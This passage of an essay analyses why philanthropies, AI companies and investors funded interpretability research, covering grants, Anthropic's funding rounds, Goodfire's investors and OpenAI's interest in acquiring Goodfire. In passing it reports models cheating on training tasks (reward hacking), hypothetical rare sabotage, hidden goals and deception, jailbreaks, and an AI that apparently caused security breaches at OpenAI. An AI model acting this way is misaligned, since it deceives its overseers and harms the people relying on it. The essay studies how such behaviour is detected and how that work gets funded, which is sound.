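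Resolution, though, argues for seeking principled reasons to expect that a model which behaves well where people can check it will also behave well where they can't. It plans to look for these reasons through theory and experiments, and to use AI for much of the work. Its research areas include learning theory, game theory and ways for weaker overseers to supervise stronger systems. Mechanistic understanding of what models know appears in one of five groups of topics, under "heuristic arguments".

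Some of Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution will probably pay for research on models' internals. But Resolution's announcement of the grant does not mention interpretability, and Coefficient Giving does not seem to have published an explanation, so there is no public evidence that interpretability was a reason for it. The grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation, and confidence in the founders, who include the UK institute's chief scientist Geoffrey Irving, may have mattered as much as any research plan.

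The grant does address the problem that Beckstead and Bergal raised in 2021, which is how a model will behave in situations that its training did not cover. They had presented interpretability as a way to deal with this problem. Five years later, the same funder made its much larger grant to an organisation that puts theory first.

### The arguments side by side

Most of the amounts below cover whole programmes, so adding them up would greatly overstate spending on interpretability. The last column lists arguments that are missing from the funder's published case, though the funder may still have found them persuasive.

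| Funder | Date | Amount | Argument stated | Argument absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, first call | 2021, grants in 2022 | $16.6 million for all directions | Finding unanticipated failures by reading networks like code; preventing bad goals in unfamiliar situations | Microscope AI; doing better than black-box methods on practical tasks |
| Open Philanthropy, six individual grants | Mostly 2022–2024 | About $3.6 million as announced | Better understanding of neural networks; training researchers | In most cases, any step from understanding to less harm |
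| Open Philanthropy, second call | 2025 | About $40 million planned for 21 areas | Partial understanding can help with practical safety tasks, if it beats simpler methods | Microscope AI; code review of a whole network |
| The Alignment Project (UK and partners) | 2025–2026 | £27 million for all areas | Detecting lies; tools for future models; editing beliefs; finding situations that trigger bad behaviour | Microscope AI |
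| White House, with DARPA and others | 2025–2026 | No figure for interpretability | Predictable AI for defence and other high-stakes uses | Hidden goals; deception |
| Schmidt Sciences, interpretability pilot | 2026 | $300,000 to $1 million per project | Detecting deception and steering models away from it | General auditing and knowledge extraction, both excluded unless tied to deception |
| Schmidt Sciences, trustworthy AI | 2026 | Up to $5 million or more per project, all topics | Internal goals, targeted edits and safety cases, all as open questions | Any claim that interpretability is the best way to answer them |
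| Coefficient Giving, grant to Resolution | 2026 | $160 million, of which $52 million is conditional | From the grantee only: theory and automation could give confidence before anyone builds superintelligence | Interpretability, in the grant announcement |

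## Why did AI companies and investors pay for interpretability?

Foundations usually publish at least a sentence about each grant, but an AI company can hire an interpretability team without explaining why. Outsiders have to infer its reasons from what its founders and researchers have said, whom it hires and what it sells. Companies also give reasons when they raise money, but they have an interest in describing their research to investors as important and profitable. These reasons are therefore weak evidence of a company's motives, though they are better evidence of which arguments it expected investors to like.

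### Anthropic before it had a product

Anthropic's founders chose to make interpretability central to the company in 2021, about two years before it released Claude. Amodei writes that they also decided to focus on language models, although most earlier interpretability research had studied image models. He attributes many of AI's dangers, including deception and misuse, to people's inability to see how models work. He published this account four years after the decision, but Anthropic's early funding announcements broadly support it.

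In May 2021 Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124 million to develop large AI systems that were "steerable, interpretable, and robust". Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the round. Other investors included Eric Schmidt and Dustin Moskovitz, two of the people behind the foundations that later funded interpretability. Anthropic told investors it expected to concentrate on research at first, so they probably weren't counting on interpretability to attract customers soon.

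Anthropic gave a more specific reason in April 2022, when it raised $580 million in a round led by Sam Bankman-Fried, then chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It wanted to build better safeguards into its models and develop tools for looking inside them to confirm that the safeguards worked. This version of the auditing argument includes a use for the understanding that researchers hoped to gain, which most of Open Philanthropy's one-sentence grant descriptions do not. The progress Anthropic could report was much more modest, as its researchers had reverse engineered some behaviour of small language models and begun to understand how large ones match patterns.

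In May 2023, with Claude already on sale, Anthropic announced another $450 million in funding without mentioning interpretability. It emphasised products for businesses and Claude's new ability to read hundreds of pages at once. It also promised models that were more transparent about their behaviour and limitations, but a developer can train a model to give more open answers without studying its internals. Anthropic wrote that same year that it was making a "big, risky bet" on mechanistic interpretability, so the omission probably reflects what it thought would interest investors rather than a change in its research. Anthropic didn't state interpretability's share of the money in any of the three announcements.

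Interpretability looks even less important to Anthropic's investors now. The company plans to sell shares to the public, and few people are likely to buy them mainly because of its interpretability team. Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026) reports that a funding round in May 2026 valued the company at $965 billion. Anthropic (2026) still describes its systems as "reliable, interpretable, and steerable" on the web page announcing the share sale. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the full filing that the core business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that Anthropic mostly treats alignment as an ordinary engineering problem.

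### Selling explanations

Amodei made a commercial case for interpretability in 2025. Some customers need to explain their decisions. Mortgage lenders, for example, may be legally required to, so they can't use a model that nobody can explain. Other businesses avoid AI in finance or safety-critical work because a few mistakes could do serious harm and they cannot set firm limits on what a model will do. Amodei hopes interpretability will help them set such limits.

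A lender would need an explanation for every applicant it turned down. If it used Anthropic's 2025 circuit tracing, roughly three out of four rejected applicants might get no adequate explanation. Prompting the model to explain its decisions would be much easier, but those explanations can be inaccurate descriptions of the model's calculations.

A lender might be content with an explanation that satisfies its regulator, even if the model reached its decision in some other way, but an auditor looking for deception needs to know what the model computed. The market for explanations will therefore help safety research only if customers or regulators can tell true explanations from merely plausible ones.

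Commercial and safety interests coincide more closely on jailbreaks, the prompts that get past a model's safeguards. Developers find jailbreaks by trying prompts, but they can't try every one. Amodei suggests that looking inside models might let developers block jailbreaks systematically and find out what dangerous knowledge a model has. A business would pay for this to stop customers from misusing its chatbot, and it could also stop someone from getting help with a biological weapon. This is still a hope, and Amodei's most memorable demonstration of controlling a model through its internals is "Golden Gate Claude". Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

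VentureBeat describes a less ambitious benefit: companies might spend less on debugging and auditing AI systems they could interpret. It also quotes the researcher Sayash Kapoor, who considers interpretability "neither necessary nor sufficient" for safe behaviour. If filters and human review work well enough, a business has little reason to pay for anything more. Customers may therefore ask whether interpretability works better than the simpler method, the same question Open Philanthropy asked applicants in 2025.

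### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind says its purpose is to work on practical safety problems, and Google also has a commercial reason to support this work. Google's researchers have developed probes for Gemini that are cheap to run, so a company with a huge number of users could use them to save a lot of money and catch more misuse.

OpenAI's reasons are harder to infer. The member of its interpretability team who argued for fully understanding networks wrote in a personal capacity, and OpenAI's account of how it measures alignment does not depend on examining models' internals.

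Researchers at all three companies give safety as a reason for their work and disagree mainly about how much of a model they need to understand. Their statements are decent evidence of their own motives, but the executives who approve their budgets could have other reasons, such as attracting good staff or improving products.

### Goodfire's investors

Goodfire sells interpretability, so its investors had to believe that somebody would pay for it. The company has announced three funding rounds.

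| Round | Amount | Lead investor | Anthropic's part | Main use of the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed, August 2024 | $7 million | Lightspeed Venture Partners | Indirect, through a fund it runs with Menlo Ventures | Tools for debugging and editing models |
| Series A, April 2025 | $50 million | Menlo Ventures | $1 million | Research, and a platform called Ember for inspecting and editing models |
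| Series B, February 2026 | $150 million, at a valuation of $1.25 billion | B Capital | Not among the named investors | Research, tools for designing models, and scientific discovery |

Goodfire's $207 million is more than 50 times Open Philanthropy's six individual interpretability grants combined, but the company also has to use that money to build and sell products.

At the seed stage, Goodfire mainly promised developers better debugging. Deng (2024), in *Goodfire raises $7M seed*, cited a McKinsey survey in which 44% of business leaders reported at least one negative consequence of unintended model behaviour. Deng said Goodfire's tools would let developers correct such behaviour with less retraining and trial-and-error prompting. Deng also wrote that the company aimed to mitigate catastrophic risks, but the partner at Lightspeed described the tools only as a basic building block for AI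 developers.

The survey shows that businesses want more reliable models, but not that interpretability is the best way to provide them. In the 2026 comparison, prompting, which Goodfire hoped to make less necessary, usually worked better than steering.

Menlo Ventures argued in *Leading Goodfire's $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* (2025) that AI models would soon be everywhere and that people would not accept being governed by black boxes. Deedy Das, a partner at Menlo, compared using such models to flying in a plane whose autopilot nobody understands, and promised businesses understanding and control. According to Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, Patrick Hsu of the Arc Institute, which developed the DNA model Evo 2, gave a scientific reason: the institute had used Goodfire's tools to extract new biological concepts from the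 model.

Investors also backed Goodfire because of its people. Its founders include Tom McGrath, who co-founded DeepMind's interpretability team, and its staff include Cammarata, who started OpenAI's with Olah. Menlo called them the best team for the problem. Another investor, Work-Bench, had known chief executive Eric Ho for more than seven years and had backed Ho's previous company, a recruiting business. *Announcing Our Investment in Goodfire* (Chesley, 2025) mentions hallucinations, bias and unreliable output, but calls the investment "a case study in community". As with some of the philanthropic grants, personal trust may have mattered as much as any theory of change.

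Amodei's reason was closer to the safety arguments. He called mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable and steerable, which he considered critical to developing powerful AI responsibly. Menlo reports that this was Anthropic's first direct investment in another company. IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese news article, puts the contribution at $1 million. The investment was a public endorsement, but it cost Anthropic little. It made up 2% of the round, and Anthropic had raised $3.5 billion the month before.

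At least one of Goodfire's backers specialises in safety. Juniper Ventures, which took part in Goodfire's first and third rounds, invests only in AI assurance, according to DNV, an investor in Juniper's second fund. Juniper's founding partner describes the work as "investing in AI Safety" in a profile published by MATS.

### What the $150 million was for

Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* describes the two main uses the company had for its platform by February 2026. One was "intentional design", or using interpretability to shape a model during training and monitor it afterwards. The other was extracting scientific knowledge from models, with partners such as the Mayo Clinic. SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) confirms the amount raised and the valuation. Work-Bench adds that some of the money would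 pay for partnerships in AI agents and the life sciences.

Goodfire also made large claims about alignment. It wants to let developers specify exactly how a model behaves, in a way that carries over to new situations, and understand how it would act in situations they cannot otherwise reproduce. The second aim is very close to what Beckstead and Bergal wanted from interpretability in 2021.

To support its approach, Goodfire presented evidence that it had reduced a model's hallucinations and found a possible sign of Alzheimer's disease. Neither result shows that Goodfire can predict how a model will behave in an unfamiliar situation or find a goal that the model is hiding. People who invested because of these results were paying for better products and scientific discoveries, and hoping for the alignment benefits as well.

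The scientific work resembles microscope AI, but its customers don't plan to give up agents. It makes models more useful to biologists, which is different from making them safer. For example, Eric Schmidt invested in this round, but Schmidt Sciences decided that its 2026 interpretability pilot would not fund knowledge extraction unless it helped address deception.

### OpenAI's interest in buying Goodfire

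In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Sam Altman and other leaders spoke to Goodfire several times during this period. According to IT之家, a senior OpenAI executive proposed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, over four times its February valuation, or making another commercial deal with it. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman took a particular interest in Cammarata's research.

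This is probably the best evidence so far that a leading developer would pay heavily for interpretability because of a safety problem. The timing suggests that OpenAI wanted to find out why its models had misbehaved, which is one of the most practical uses of interpretability. But OpenAI never paid the $5 billion, and it could have had other motives, such as hiring the researchers, training better models or keeping the technology from competitors.

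Goodfire's managers thought the company might be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold to several developers. Staying independent was also good for safety, because a company that owned Goodfire could have kept its tools from everyone else. Goodfire later became one of OpenAI's outside assessors. However, only a few companies build the most capable models, and a supplier that gets much of its income from them has a reason to avoid publishing results that embarrass them.

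### What customers can see

Customers pay most readily to fix problems they notice. Suppose a business uses a model for a million tasks a month and 20,000 go wrong. A tool that halves the errors prevents 10,000 failures a month, and the business can easily check that it works. If the model also sabotages one task in ten million, that is one case every ten months on average, and the business might mistake it for an ordinary error. The business could hardly tell whether a tool catches sabotage, so it has little reason to pay more for one that does.

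Reward hacking is the best example of a problem that matters to both customers and safety researchers. A developer wastes money when a model learns to cheat on its training tasks, and Goodfire has found cheating common enough for probes to detect it well. Commercial money can also pay for basic research and engineering that others can use. For example, Goodfire is funded by investors, but auditors elsewhere can build on its findings about readable neurons.

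Using models' internals to guide their training seems to be the most commercially valuable use of interpretability, but it could make audits less reliable. Goodfire wants to do this, and Amodei advised against it in the same month that Anthropic invested in Goodfire. A company that ignored his advice might get a better product immediately and not discover for years that its detectors had stopped working.

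Commercial demand for finding hidden goals is therefore likely to be weak until a serious incident occurs, as one did at OpenAI, or until someone requires inspection before a sale. Large customers, insurers or governments could refuse to accept a model unless independent auditors had inspected it and published how often their methods missed known problems. Developers would then have a financial reason to pay for detection, even though ordinary users would never notice it.
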